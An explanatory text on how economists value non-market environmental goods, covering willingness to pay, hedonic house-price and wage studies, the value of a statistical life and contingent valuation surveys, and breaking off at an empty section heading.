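# How economists measure values that behaviour does not reveal: lessons from environmental valuation

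## What it means to value something nobody buys

Environmental valuation is the branch of economics that estimates, in money, what people would give up for things nobody sells, such as clean air, an undeveloped coast or the survival of a species. Governments use the estimates to weigh a policy's benefits against its costs, and lawyers have used them in damage claims after oil spills. OECD's *Contingent valuation method*, a chapter of guidance on cost-benefit analysis, traces the idea of asking people directly to the economist von Ciriacy-Wantrup in 1947, and its first application, a study of outdoor recreation, to 1963. By 2011 a bibliography of such surveys had more than 7,500 entries from over 130 countries. The economist Jerry Hausman, a long-standing critic, still called the technique "hopeless" in 2012. Much of the dispute is about how to tell a good estimate from a bad one.

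Suppose a government is considering buying a large wetland on a remote coast to stop developers from draining it. A few thousand people a year go there to fish or watch birds. Most of the taxpayers who would pay for the purchase will never see the wetland.

### Willingness to pay and willingness to accept

Economists express the worth of the programme to one person as a change in income. Her willingness to pay (WTP) is the most she would give up to have the wetland protected. If she paid exactly that much, she would be no better and no worse off than if developers drained the wetland and she kept her money. Her willingness to accept (WTA) is the least she would take to go without the programme. Write v(Q, y) for the well-being she reaches when the environment is in state Q and her income is y, with all prices fixed. With Q₀ for the drained wetland and Q₁ for the protected one:

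v(Q₀, y) = v(Q₁, y − WTP)

v(Q₀, y + WTA) = v(Q₁, y)

*Reliability and Validity in Nonmarket Valuation* (Bishop and Boyle, 2018) defines a person's "true value" by the willingness-to-pay (WTP) equation.

Suppose she earns $40,000 and her well-being equals her income multiplied by an index of environmental quality, which is 1.002 if the programme saves the wetland and 1 if the wetland is lost. Without the programme, her well-being is 40,000. With it, she could give up $79.84 and be just as well off, since 39,920.16 × 1.002 = 40,000, so her WTP is $79.84. Her WTA is $80, the compensation she would need without the programme to reach 40,080, the level she would have had with it. The two differ by only 16 cents here, but in surveys and experiments the gap is often far wider, for reasons economists dispute. A neighbour with identical tastes and an income of $10,000 has a WTP of $19.96. WTP therefore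 depends on what people can afford as well as how strongly they feel, and adding up many people's WTP gives the rich more weight than the poor.

Whether to measure willingness to pay (WTP) or willingness to accept compensation (WTA) depends on what people already have a right to. WTP is the right measure when they would be gaining a protected wetland to which they have no claim, and WTA when a tanker fouls a wetland that is already theirs. Arrow, Solow and colleagues (1993) accepted that WTA is the conceptually correct measure of harm already done in *Report of the NOAA Panel on Contingent Valuation*, written for the US agency that had to set rules for oil-spill damages. But they noted that nearly all surveys ask what people would pay to prevent a similar accident, because researchers fear unrealistically high answers to questions about compensation. Carson, Flores and Meade (2000) add in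 *Contingent Valuation* that WTA is also hard to measure in practice because many respondents do not believe they have the right to sell something the public owns.

### Public goods and free riding

Shoppers reveal their WTP for bread when they buy it. They don't reveal their WTP for protecting the wetland this way, because its protection is a public good: one person can enjoy it without leaving less for others, and nobody can be excluded. Paul Samuelson gave the theory of such goods its modern form in 1954. In a 1955 passage reproduced in Knowledge Ecology International's *Social Goods*, he explained that individual portions of a private good add up to the total, while each person's consumption of a public good equals the total. A public good is therefore worth providing when the sum of everyone's WTP exceeds the cost, even if no single person's WTP comes close.

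It is hard to get people to reveal those amounts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Goods* gives an example in which Bob and Sally each value a good at 100 and it costs 150. If they split the bill, each comes out 25 ahead. If Bob alone pays, he loses 50 and Sally gains 100. Whatever Sally does, Bob does better by keeping his money, and the same holds for her, so neither contributes and both miss a good that was worth having. The same problem arises when a million households each have a WTP of $80 for a wetland programme that costs $50 million. The programme is worth $80 million to them in total, but no single household's payment decides whether it goes ahead.

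Samuelson argued that each person gains by pretending to want a public good less than he really does. "It is in the selfish interest of each person to give false signals", he wrote, in a line quoted in Economic Sociology & Political Economy's *Chicago is not so much a place as a state of mind* (2017). A government that knew everyone's preferences could tax each citizen in line with the benefit he receives and supply the right amount. Hammond, in *The Economist as Social Physician*, a history of these papers, stresses that Samuelson never doubted that a best level of provision exists but offered no workable way to find it. In *Diagrammatic Exposition of a Theory of Public Expenditure*, Samuelson held that no decentralised market or voting mechanism could compute this optimum.

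One weakness of voting is that it doesn't measure how much each voter cares. Krutilla (1967), an economist at the research institute Resources for the Future, described the result when an agency decides what to do with each river separately. If more people like boating on reservoirs than canoeing in white water, the majority wins each decision, and eventually no wild river remains for the minority, however strong its preference. Krutilla wanted agencies to weigh the strength of demand as well as the number of people who share it. Summing WTP is one way to do that, though it gives more weight to the preferences of the rich.

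### Use value and passive-use value

Krutilla's more radical proposal concerned people who, unlike canoeists, never go to the river. Banzhaf (2016) recounts how he came to it in *The Environmental Turn in Natural Resource Economics*. In 1958, Krutilla and Otto Eckstein had compared rival plans to dam Hells Canyon on the Snake River, and had treated wilderness preservation as a consideration outside economic efficiency. In the article "Conservation Reconsidered", also from 1967, Krutilla treated it as part of economic efficiency. He argued that some people feel the loss of a species or a landscape as "genuine relative impoverishment", so the survival of such things is part of their real income. On this view, draining a wetland can reduce real income even if nobody ever visited it.

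Krutilla also gave reasons to think that the usual accounts favoured development. A government that protects the wetland today can still drain it in twenty years, but draining it is irreversible. Someone with no present interest in the place might therefore value keeping the choice open, and economists call this option value. Technology also keeps finding substitutes for timber and ore but not for unspoiled landscapes, for which demand seemed to be growing.

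Economists now divide the total value of the wetland into use value, which anglers and birdwatchers get by being there, and passive-use value, which people place on things they do not use. Passive-use value is also called non-use value, or existence value where people care only that the thing exists.

Economists disagree about whether passive-use value belongs in an economic assessment. Carson and colleagues illustrate this with a tract of land that could become either a coal mine or an endangered-species sanctuary closed to all visitors. Some economists would enter the sanctuary's benefits as zero. Others accept that the benefits are real but think nobody can put them in money, and would leave the decision to politicians or experts. A third group thinks surveys can measure them. Entering zero is hard to defend as a finding about people's preferences, because the figure would be the same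 however many citizens were willing to pay for the sanctuary. Experts could decide without publishing a figure, but they would still have to judge how much coal is worth giving up to protect the species.

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman and the economist Jack Knetsch raised a subtler objection in 1992. They argued that people who offer money for such causes are buying moral satisfaction, a "warm glow", and that this is not the economic value of the good. Carson and colleagues reply that in economic theory satisfaction counts whatever the motive behind it. That answers whether such feelings may count, but not whether a respondent who names $80 is valuing *this wetland* or the pleasure of backing a good cause. Only evidence about patterns in people's responses can settle that.

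### How much behaviour reveals

Suppose oil reaches the wetland. The loss to commercial fishermen is the missing catch multiplied by the price of fish, less the costs they save by not fishing, and anyone with the records can calculate it. When a value has no price of its own, economists have to estimate it indirectly, using something that does have a price.

Economists can learn a good deal about how much people value local air quality from house prices, because buyers pay more for houses where the air is cleaner. But this works only within the range that the market offers, because no buyer can choose air cleaner than that of the cleanest district in the city.

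Recreation leaves less direct evidence of value. An angler who drives three hours to the wetland spends fuel and time on the visit, even if entry is free. The travel-cost method treats that fuel and time as the price of a trip. Economists compare how often people come from different distances to estimate how visits fall as the price rises. They use this demand curve to work out how much visitors gain beyond what the trip costs them, a figure that excludes any value the wetland has apart from visits.

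Sometimes the behaviour exists but nobody can observe it. *The Role of Stated Preference Valuation Methods in Understanding Choices* (Hanley and Czajkowski, 2019) includes illegal hunting around the Serengeti among its cases. Researchers asked households to choose between hypothetical ways of making a living, and estimated that a household would need between 0.5 and 9.5 extra cows, depending on its wealth, to make up for a week without hunting.

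A taxpayer who will never visit the wetland makes no trip and buys no house or other good that would reveal how much she values it. Arrow and colleagues wrote that there seem to be "neither obvious nor even subtle behavioral trails" to passive-use values. Donations to conservation groups are a poor measure because a free rider who cares a great deal may give nothing and, as Carson and colleagues point out, the groups often cannot supply the good anyway. Behaviour reveals similarly little about the value people place on reducing risks that will arise after their death. A bequest shows that someone cares about her heirs, but not what she would pay to make a flood in the next century less likely.

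### Revealed and stated preference

Economists infer revealed preferences from what people actually buy, choose or do, and stated preferences from how people answer questions about described choices. Most economists trust revealed preferences more, because people give something up when they make real choices. Stated preferences can be used to value a wider range of things. Researchers can describe a park that does not yet exist, vary its features and see how the answers change, and they can include passive-use value. But the answers are at risk of hypothetical bias, a difference between what people say they would pay and what they pay when the payment is real.

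Four methods recur in the chapters that follow.

| Method | Data | What economists infer | What stays out of reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonic pricing | House prices or wages | WTP for slightly more of an amenity or slightly less risk | Passive-use value; conditions that no market offers |
| Contingent valuation | Answers on whether to pay a stated cost for one described change | WTP for the change as a whole | The worth of each separate feature; proof that people would pay |
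| Choice experiment | Repeated choices among options that differ in several attributes, including cost | WTP for each attribute | Anything the attributes omit; proof that people would pay |
| Deliberative valuation | Values or recommendations that people give after information and group discussion | What participants think on reflection | What people who took no part in the discussion think |

A contingent valuation survey about the wetland might ask a respondent whether she would vote for the protection programme if it added $80 to her taxes. A choice experiment would ask her to choose repeatedly among versions of the programme that differ in area, number of birds, visitor facilities and cost. In their 2017 guidance, Johnston, Boyle and colleagues distinguish the two methods by the choice experiment's use of these attributes, though they note that some practitioners prefer other terms.

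### How to test a measure of something unobservable

Economists cannot observe WTP directly with any of these methods, because it is the payment at which a person would be exactly indifferent, and indifference is a state of mind. Bishop and Boyle compare this to intelligence testing, where psychologists also have a score and a theory but cannot observe intelligence directly. They divide the accuracy of an estimate into reliability and validity. In their analogy of an archer, reliability is how tightly the arrows cluster, and validity is whether they cluster around the bull's eye.

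The distinction matters because a larger sample reduces only scatter. The standard error of an average is s/√n, where s is the spread of individual values and n is the number of people, so quadrupling the number of respondents halves it. If true average WTP for the wetland were $80 and a large survey gave $120 with a standard error of $3, the result would be reliable but wrong. Researchers often check reliability by repeating a survey later, which assumes that nothing relevant has changed in between. Loureiro and Loomis found that a 2009 survey gave a significantly lower value for the damage from a Spanish oil spill than a 2006 survey did. They attributed the drop to the recession between the two surveys, not to a fault in the survey.

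Validity is harder to establish, and Bishop and Boyle sort the evidence for it into three kinds.

A study has *content validity* if every step, from the description of the good to the statistics, is suited to measuring true value. A vague description of the wetland fails this test because respondents will imagine the missing details for themselves. Some design choices have no ideal option. For example, a tax is often the most realistic way to charge for a public programme, but many people dislike taxes so much that they probably give lower values.

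*Construct validity* concerns whether results vary as theory and common sense predict. Fewer people should accept the programme at $200 than at $20, and willingness to pay should generally rise with income and with the area protected. Researchers often test for *convergent validity*, a form of construct validity, by estimating the same value with two methods and comparing the figures. Agreement supports the estimates but does not prove them correct, since both methods may err in the same direction.

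Researchers test *criterion validity* by comparing a value estimate with a measure that people already trust, usually real payments. Bishop and Boyle consider this the strongest of the three kinds of evidence, provided that the measure deserves that trust.

This evidence is also scarcest for the wetland. A researcher can ask people how many strawberries they would buy at a given price and then count how many they do buy, but the value of strawberries can be learned without a survey. Where a survey is the only source, there are no sales to compare it with. Arrow and colleagues pointed out that any method of measuring passive-use value, not just surveys, would have this problem.

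Experimenters can partly get around this problem by giving people a real chance to pay, for example by inviting donations to protect a habitat. But people can free ride on others' donations, so the total may fall short of true willingness to pay, and a survey estimate that exceeds it may be less wrong than it looks. A binding referendum on a tax is a better check, because everyone pays if the measure passes. Such votes are rare, though, and each shows only how many people accept a single price. Applying a good result from strawberries or a local ballot to a remote wetland also requires assuming that people answer both kinds of question in the same way, which is very hard to test. Confidence in estimates of passive-use value therefore depends largely on construct validity. Arrow and colleagues called some form of internal consistency "the least we would need" before trusting that the answers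 correspond to anything real.

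## Evidence from house prices and wages

Economists use hedonic pricing to infer the value of clean air from house prices, and the value of safety from the extra pay in dangerous jobs. Because people actually paid these prices and took these jobs, economists often use the results to check survey estimates. But economists find it hard to tell which of a neighbourhood's many features buyers were paying for, and whether buyers knew about the feature being studied.

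### Rosen's model of prices and choices

By 1967 economists were already measuring how house prices varied with air pollution, but they had no theory of what the correlation meant. Rosen's *Hedonic Prices and Implicit Markets* (1974) supplied one. He treated a product as a bundle of characteristics that buyers cannot take apart. In his example, two 6-foot cars are no substitute for a 12-foot car, because nobody can drive both at once. Likewise, a buyer who wants clean air and a third bedroom has to find a house with both.

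A buyer learns the price schedule by comparing many houses. The schedule gives the lowest market price for each combination of features, and no single buyer or seller can change it. The price of a house with air quality a is p(a), holding the number of bedrooms and everything else fixed.

If her income is y, she has y − p(a) left for everything else. Her well-being U depends on this remainder and on the air. Rosen defined her bid, θ(a), as the most she could pay for a house with air quality a and still reach a given level of well-being u:

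U(y − θ(a), a) = u

As the air gets cleaner, her bid rises by just enough to keep her well-being constant. The slope of the bid is therefore the amount she would pay for slightly cleaner air, which economists call her marginal WTP. This slope is θ′(a) = Uₐ/Uₓ, where Uₐ is the well-being she gets from a little more clean air and Uₓ is the well-being from another dollar.

She does best at a house where the price schedule is exactly as steep as her bid:

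p′(a) = θ′(a) = marginal WTP

Suppose that one more unit of clean air adds $4,000 to the price of a house. If a buyer would pay $5,000 for that unit, she gains by choosing a cleaner district. If she would pay only $3,000, she gains by choosing a dirtier one and saving the $4,000. She will be satisfied with her district only when the extra unit is worth $4,000 to her.

Buyers who care more about the air, or have more money, choose houses further along the schedule, where its slope may be different. The slope at each house therefore measures the marginal WTP of only the household that bought it. Sellers also shape the schedule, since each point on it is a price at which some builder or owner is willing to supply that bundle. For this reason Rosen warned that such data "contain less information than is commonly supposed".

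### From a price coefficient to dollars

Fine-particle pollution (PM2.5) consists of particles less than 2.5 micrometres across, and scientists measure it in micrograms per cubic metre of air. Suppose an economist compares house sales across a city and estimates:

ln P = constant − 0.01 × PM2.5 + terms for floor area, schools and so on

The coefficient means that each extra microgram lowers the price of a house by about 1%. The number is invented but plausible. Chay and Greenstone (1998), in *Does Air Quality Matter?*, found that a one-unit reduction in total suspended particulates, a measure that includes much larger particles, raised home values by 0.7% to 1.5%. On a $400,000 house, 1% is $4,000, so the household that bought it has a marginal WTP of $4,000 per microgram.

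The $4,000 is a single payment for many years of cleaner air. If the household could earn 5% on its money, tying up $4,000 in the house costs it $200 a year, which is its annual marginal WTP. At 3%, the figure is $120. The conversion also depends on what buyers expect. If they think the district's advantage will last only ten years, the same $4,000 at 5% works out at $518 a year. Bishop, Kuminoff and colleagues (2020), in *Best Practices for Using Hedonic Property Value Models*, warn that ignoring such expectations may make estimates of marginal WTP too high or too low.

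### Why a large improvement needs a demand curve

Suppose a regulation would cut PM2.5 by 5 micrograms. At $200 per microgram, the improvement would be worth $1,000 a year, but the household probably values the fifth microgram less than the first. If its marginal WTP falls by $20 with each microgram removed, the improvement is worth $750 a year. If it falls by $40, the improvement is worth $500. The household's purchase is equally consistent with all three figures, because it reveals only one point on the household's demand curve.

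Rosen proposed a second stage to estimate the rest of the curve. The economist calculates the slope of the price schedule at each buyer's house, then relates these slopes to the amount of clean air each buyer chose and to the buyer's income, age and education. But people who care a great deal about clean air move to clean districts, so the difference in marginal WTP between a household in a clean district and one in a dirty district reflects both how much clean air each already has and how much each cares about it. Buyers within one city also face the same price schedule, so the economist can't observe how a given kind of buyer would respond to different prices.

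Rosen showed that if all buyers were identical, the price schedule would trace out their demand. But buyers differ, and in 1987 Epple and Bartik each showed that sorting by taste undermines the second stage. *Does Hazardous Waste Matter?* (Greenstone and Gallagher 2005) quotes a 1986 passage in which Rosen conceded that data from one market at one time cannot reveal buyers' preferences. Economists can compare buyers across cities or years with different price schedules, but they must then assume that similar buyers in different places have similar tastes. Bishop and colleagues limit their recommendations to marginal WTP and leave best practice for estimating demand to future research.

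### Separating clean air from the rest of the neighbourhood

Even the slope of house prices against air quality is hard to estimate. If wealthy families move to districts with clean air and then vote to spend more on the schools, an economist who leaves out school quality will credit the air with part of what buyers paid for the schools. The error can also go the other way. A busy city centre has dirty air, but its many well-paid jobs raise house prices, so some simple comparisons imply that buyers prefer pollution.

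Chay and Greenstone (2005), in *Does air quality matter?*, used the US Clean Air Act to separate the effect of air pollution on house prices from other influences. Counties where particulates exceeded a federal ceiling had "nonattainment" status, and polluters there faced strict rules. Chay and Greenstone used this status as an instrumental variable, a source of change in pollution that should have no other link to house prices. For example, if pollution fell by 10% more in the regulated counties than elsewhere, and house values rose by 2.5% more, then each 1% fall in pollution would have raised values by 0.25%. They estimated that each 1% fall raised values by between 0.20% and 0.35%, and attributed a $45 billion rise in housing values in the nonattainment counties between 1970 and 1980 to cleaner air. Their estimates varied much less with the choice of statistical model than those from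 simple comparisons did. The method requires that regulation affected house prices only through air quality. If the rules also eliminated factory jobs, for example, the job losses would have lowered house prices, and the estimates would understate the benefit of cleaner air.

This better design still produced low values. Sullivan (2016), in *The True Cost of Air Pollution*, put Chay and Greenstone's marginal WTP at $191 per unit of particulates, slightly below the $233 to $260 from a 1995 review of older studies. He considered such values puzzlingly low because they were a fraction of the cost of the deaths that pollution causes, and because house prices responded clearly to school funding, crime and childhood cancer risk. One possible explanation is that buyers notice a good school more easily than particulates.

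Greenstone and Gallagher found an even smaller effect when they studied Superfund, the US programme for cleaning up toxic-waste sites. In the early 1980s the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) narrowed nearly 15,000 sites to the 690 most dangerous, but it had money for only 400 clean-ups. It scored each site's risk from 0 to 100 and chose the 400 with the highest scores, which put the cut-off at 28.5. Because the agency set the cut-off after scoring the sites, nobody could have adjusted a favoured site's score to get it just above 28.5. The scores were also crude, so sites just above and just below the cut-off may have been about equally dangerous.

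Greenstone and Gallagher compared the areas around the 400 chosen sites with those around the 290 that narrowly missed being chosen. In both 1990 and 2000, the differences in house values, rents, housing supply and population were small and statistically indistinguishable from zero. The average clean-up cost $43 million. All the housing within two miles of an average site was worth about $311 million in 1980, so prices there would have had to rise by roughly 14% to match the cost. In a conventional comparison of areas near Superfund sites with the rest of the country, the gains appeared to exceed the costs, so the choice of comparison group can change the conclusion.

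The near-zero result may partly reflect the size of the areas studied. Census tracts hold about 4,000 people each, while a clean-up may benefit only a few streets. Bishop and colleagues cite work by Gamper-Rabindran and Timmins, who found that studies of the median house in a neighbourhood understate the benefits, because toxic sites tend to be near the cheapest houses. Cassidy, Hill and Ma (2022), in *Who Benefits from Hazardous Waste Cleanups?*, reached a compatible result for a different federal programme, which covers more than 3,500 sites. In their August 2025 revision, clean-ups raised prices significantly only for nearby homes, and mostly for cheaper ones. This suggests that buyers do care about toxic waste, though it does not show that Superfund's benefits exceeded its costs.

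An outbreak of disease can also serve as a natural experiment. Jones, Flanders and colleagues counted sixteen cases of acute leukaemia between 1997 and 2002 among children who had lived in Churchill County, Nevada, where fewer than two would have been normal. Lucas Davis studied the effect on house prices using sales from Churchill and neighbouring Lyon County between 1990 and 2003. He later released the sales data in *Replication data for The Effect of Health Risk on Housing Values* (Davis 2004). The houses in Churchill had not changed, but buyers had new reason to think the place dangerous. Prices responded to the risk, and Bishop and colleagues note that his results held up under several assumptions about how buyers formed their beliefs. Those assumptions matter because investigators never found an environmental cause for the cases, so nobody could measure the risk buyers were reacting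 to.

Bishop and colleagues turned the lessons of such studies into practical advice. They recommend that researchers:

- treat a single metropolitan area over a few years as the market, so that identical houses sell for the same price throughout it;
- use the actual sale prices of individual houses, not medians or owners' own estimates;
- remove sales between relatives, foreclosures and obvious errors, such as a house with 1,800 bedrooms;
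- let the price schedule curve, instead of assuming a straight line;
- find a source of variation in the amenity that is unrelated to the neighbourhood's other features, and report how far the results depend on each modelling choice.

Boundaries are one source of such variation. Houses a quarter of a mile apart may share the same shops and air but belong to different school zones, so a jump in price at the boundary probably reflects the schools. This works less well if richer families gather on the side with the better schools and improve it in other ways.

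### Whether a change in prices measures a change in welfare

Before-and-after studies compare price changes in places that improve with price changes elsewhere. This removes the effect of neighbourhood features that stay the same, but it mixes two price schedules, one from before the improvement and one from after. For instance, if cleaner air becomes common, buyers may pay less for it everywhere.

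Suppose each unit of air quality adds $4,000 to the price of a house at first and $3,000 later. A regulated district improves from 10 units to 12, so air quality's contribution to the price of a house there falls from $40,000 to $36,000. An unregulated district stays at 14 units, and the contribution there falls from $56,000 to $42,000. Prices therefore fall by $10,000 less in the regulated district, which improved by 2 units. This suggests a marginal WTP of $5,000 per unit, although no buyer had that marginal WTP in either period.

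Bishop and colleagues report that Kuminoff and Pope found errors of this kind in data on school quality in five US metropolitan areas between 2003 and 2007. A before-and-after design that assumed a fixed price schedule would have underestimated marginal WTP by 75%, while simple comparisons between neighbourhoods would have overestimated it by 94%. A better method for identifying who bought cleaner air or better schools therefore does not necessarily give a better measure of their value.

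Researchers can reduce the error by estimating a separate schedule for each period. In *Which hedonic models can we trust*, Kuminoff, Parmeter and Pope (2010) tested several designs on simulated housing markets, where they knew the true values. The estimates became much more accurate when the researchers combined a flexible price schedule with controls for neighbourhood, a quasi-experimental design and an allowance for change over time. Banzhaf later showed that separate schedules can give a lower bound on the total welfare gain, even if moving is costly. Estimating this bound requires weaker assumptions than measuring the gain exactly.

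If builders can easily add houses in a district where the air has improved, prices there may hardly rise, because newcomers fill new houses instead of bidding up the old ones. *Where does Air Quality Matter?* (Chakma and Krause, 2024) found that after the US tightened its PM2.5 standards, cleaner air raised prices more where housing supply was inelastic. So a small price effect doesn't show that people put a low value on cleaner air unless the number of houses stayed about the same. Greenstone and Gallagher therefore checked for new construction around Superfund sites and found little.

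Price gains also do not necessarily go to the residents. In Greenstone and Gallagher's model, a clean-up raises rents, and tenants who care more about the environment replace those who care less. If moving is free, tenants end up no better or worse off, and landowners collect the whole gain. If moving is expensive, the tenants who leave are worse off.

### Wages and the value of a statistical life

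Dangerous jobs often pay more than safe jobs that need similar skills. Rosen's model applies here with the signs reversed. A worker faces a schedule of wages and risks, and chooses the job where the extra pay for slightly more risk just compensates her for it. For very small risks, the least she would accept to take on the risk is close to the most she would pay to avoid it.

Economists express the result as the value of a statistical life (VSL), which is WTP for a small cut in the risk of death, divided by the size of the cut. If someone would pay $100 to reduce her risk by 1 in 10,000, then:

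VSL = $100 ÷ (1/10,000) = $1 million

*Valuation of Health Risks*, a survey of the field, illustrates this with a population of 10,000 in which cancer kills five people a year. A screening programme would reduce that to four. If people would pay an average of $100 each for the programme, together they would pay $1 million to prevent one death, without knowing whose, so the VSL is $1 million. It is not the amount anyone would pay to save a particular person, or the amount that person would accept in exchange for certain death.

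The theory behind it starts with a person who has wealth w and survives the year with probability p. Write A(w) for the value of her wealth to her if she lives and D(w) for its value if she dies, for example as a bequest. Her expected well-being is p·A(w) + (1 − p)·D(w). The rate at which she could give up wealth for a better chance of survival and stay equally well off is:

VSL = [A(w) − D(w)] ÷ [p·A′(w) + (1 − p)·D′(w)]

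The numerator is how much better living is than dying, and the denominator is the expected benefit of one more dollar. Richer people have a higher VSL because they have more to lose and would miss each dollar less. People already at high risk also have a higher VSL, which economists call the dead-anyway effect, because money is worth less to someone who may not live to spend it. The effect of age is less clear. In a model where people can save but not borrow, VSL rises and then falls over a lifetime, but if they can also borrow, it falls steadily.

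To estimate VSL from wages, economists relate pay to the rate of fatal accidents in each job, holding education, experience and other factors constant. In *The Limits of Self-Interest*, Finkel and Johnson (2018) give the example of workers who earn an extra $1,000 a year for an added annual risk of death of 1 in 5,000, which implies a VSL of $5 million. In 2015 the EPA and the Department of Transportation both used a higher figure, $9.4 million, and the department worked with a range of $5.2 million to $13 million.

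*The Marginal Cost of Mortality Risk Reduction*, by Bishop, Kuminoff and colleagues, uses house prices to estimate how much more older Americans pay to live where death rates are lower. Cutting the annual risk of death by 1 in 1,000 costs $1,346 a year for a 67-year-old and $246 for an 87-year-old, or $1.3 million and $246,000 per statistical life. These estimates are about a fifth the size of comparable ones from wages. However, they measure what safety costs in the housing market, which equals what people would pay for it only if buyers know which places are safer. A retiree who doesn't know that death rates differ between two towns may buy safety cheaply without meaning to.

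The same doubt applies to wages, because workers may not know how dangerous their jobs are. If miners underestimate the danger, they will accept too small a premium, and the VSL estimated from their wages will be too low. Finkel and Johnson add that wages depend on workers' bargaining power. If someone has only one job offer, her accepting it reveals little about how she would trade pay for safety. People who mind danger least are also the most likely to take dangerous jobs, so their premium may be smaller than what other people would demand.

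Publication bias tends to make the average published estimate too high. Economists expect riskier jobs to pay more, so a researcher who finds no premium, or a negative one, may assume that something went wrong and not publish the result. Inaccurate accident data tend to have the opposite effect, because random errors in the risk figures weaken the estimated link between risk and pay. Finkel and Johnson cite a 2015 analysis of publication bias in which Viscusi found that including older studies with less accurate counts of deaths led to underestimates of the VSL. The two errors may not cancel out, so a VSL of $9.4 million is less certain than it looks.

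Finkel and Johnson also object to using private choices about tiny risks to judge public rules that cost hundreds of millions of dollars. They asked 744 Americans about rules on that scale, and the answers implied an average value of between $5.5 million and $31.5 million per life, depending on how the researchers treated extreme answers. People thinking about a regulation may count other people's safety, which a worker bargaining over her own pay has no reason to do. The range is so wide that it is hard to say how much difference this makes.

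### What the method needs from the market

Prices reveal WTP only if buyers know about the amenity. Currie, Davis and colleagues (2015), in *Do Housing Prices Reflect Environmental Health Risks?*, tested this with 1,600 openings and closings of plants that emit toxic pollutants. House values within a mile fell by 1.5% when a plant opened and rose by 1.5% when one closed. Most of the price effect was within half a mile, but the researchers found harm to infants' health up to a mile away. Families in the outer half-mile seem to have borne some of the risk without paying much less for their houses.

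News can also move prices when pollution hasn't changed. *The Impact of Carcinogenic Risk Exposure on Housing Values* reports that after US authorities reclassified certain chemicals as carcinogens, house values within three miles of plants that had emitted them fell by 1% to 2% compared with houses further away, and by more where the media had a stronger presence. Similarly, Bishop and colleagues describe how prices near one airport adjusted after a law required estate agents to disclose airport noise. In both cases, earlier prices had reflected buyers' incomplete knowledge.

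Buyers also have to be free to choose among many combinations of price and amenity. Moving costs need not distort the estimate if they are the same for every house in a city, because they don't affect the choice between districts. They distort it more when the alternative is in another city and would mean a new job. Discrimination is a more basic problem, because a family that sellers or landlords turn away from clean districts may live with dirty air even if it would pay a lot to avoid it.

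Finally, the good has to vary within the housing market. Economists can value air quality from house prices because it differs from one district to the next. They can learn much less this way about a city's climate, which is nearly the same at every address.

Passive-use value is an extreme case because it does not depend on where a person lives. People who buy houses beside the remote wetland that developers want to drain may pay extra for the view and the birdwatching, and a hedonic study could measure that premium. But people can have the satisfaction of knowing that the wetland survives wherever in the country they live, so it adds nothing to the difference between house prices. Even the neighbours' premium leaves out whatever they would still care about if they moved away. A perfectly executed study could therefore find that the wetland has no effect on house prices, even if millions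 of people would pay to protect it.

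## Contingent valuation: asking for a vote on one programme at a stated cost

House prices cannot show what distant taxpayers would pay to save the remote wetland, so economists ask the taxpayers. In a contingent valuation survey, each respondent votes yes or no on one programme at one stated cost. The cost varies across respondents, and the researcher infers willingness to pay from how support falls as the cost rises. This method works well with clean data, but most surveys have produced very messy data.

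### From bidding games to a single vote

Howard Bowen suggested in 1943 that polls could stand in for votes on public goods, and Ciriacy-Wantrup made a similar proposal in 1947. Bowen reasoned that voting was "the closest substitute for consumer choice" where nobody can buy the good individually. According to Carson (2012), they concluded that a well-structured survey of a representative sample might reveal demand when there is no ballot. Samuelson's 1954 paper on public goods soon raised a problem for this proposal. Carson and colleagues point out that Samuelson specifically listed questionnaires among the devices that a selfish person could exploit by misstating what she wants.

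Robert Davis, the first economist to carry out such a survey, had not heard of Ciriacy-Wantrup's suggestion. As a doctoral student at Harvard, he sat in on a course in survey methods and decided that an interviewer could "approximate a market" by acting as a seller seeking the highest bid. Resources' *Willing to Pay* describes his survey of 185 hunters, fishermen and campers in the Maine woods. The interviewer raised or lowered the cost of the visit until the visitor's answer changed. Households' willingness to pay ranged from nothing to $16.66 a day, and was most often between $1 and $2.

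Researchers soon found that the interviewer's opening bid in this "bidding game" influenced the respondent's final bid. Hanemann's *Some Issues in Continuous- and Discrete-Response Contingent Valuation Studies* describes an experiment on permits for a one-day deer hunt in Wisconsin. Among hunters who could not actually buy a permit, those who heard a higher opening bid finished with a higher one, but the opening bid made no significant difference among hunters who could buy one.

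Bishop and Heberlein (1979), in *Measuring Values of Extramarket Goods*, replaced the bidding with a single offer. They mailed cheques for between $1 and $200 to 237 Wisconsin hunters who held permits to shoot one goose, and told each hunter to return either the cheque or the permit. They made hypothetical offers to a separate sample. The real offers implied an average value of $63 per permit, and the hypothetical ones $101. Other researchers quickly adopted the yes/no question because it was simple and resembled a purchase at a posted price. For public goods, they later framed it as a vote.

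### What the respondent reads

A modern questionnaire usually begins with the survey's sponsor and general topic, followed by questions about what the respondent already knows and thinks. The researcher then has to describe the good, which for the wetland means saying where it is, how large it is, which birds live there and what the developers plan to do. Photographs can help. Randall, Ives and Eastman used them to show different levels of haze when they valued clear air in the American Southwest in 1974. Carson and colleagues want the description to satisfy technical experts and still make sense to the general public, which can be difficult when the good is an ecosystem.

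Next, the survey must tell the respondent what the government's programme would do to protect the wetland and what would happen without it. Her answer measures the value she places on this programme, not on the wetland itself. If she loves the birds but doubts that buying the land would keep the developers out, she may vote against the programme.

The payment vehicle is how a respondent would pay, for example through a one-off tax or a higher water bill. *A Meta-Analysis of SBC Contingent Valuation* (Whitehead, Haab and colleagues, 2025) covers 51 published studies that used a single yes/no question. In 22% of them the payment was a donation, and in 53% respondents would have paid only once. Both details affect what the answers mean. A respondent can support a donation scheme in a survey and leave the giving to others. A tax would bind everyone, which is one of the conditions under which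 voting truthfully is her best strategy.

Arrow and colleagues wanted researchers to remind respondents, just before the vote, that paying for the programme would leave them less to spend on other things. Otherwise someone might agree to pay $80 for this wetland without considering the other good causes she might want to support.

The question might read: "If the programme goes ahead, your household will pay $80 in extra tax this year. Would you vote for it or against it?" Other respondents see the same text with $20 or $200 in place of $80. The researcher assigns the costs at random, so the people who see $200 should be much like those who see $20, and any difference in their support is due to the cost or to chance.

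A respondent might say yes to please the interviewer. Carson and colleagues report a test of this with a questionnaire written for an oil-spill case. Half of the respondents answered aloud, as usual. The others wrote down their vote and put it in a locked ballot box in a sealed envelope. Willingness to pay did not differ significantly between the two groups, so the desire to please seems to have had little effect, at least with trained interviewers and that questionnaire.

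After the vote, the researcher asks why the respondent voted as she did, and whether she understood the programme and believed it would work. These questions help identify protest answers, in which people reject some part of the exercise instead of weighing the programme against its cost. The survey ends with questions about income, age and other characteristics, which researchers use to check whether votes vary as theory predicts.

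### From votes to a fitted curve

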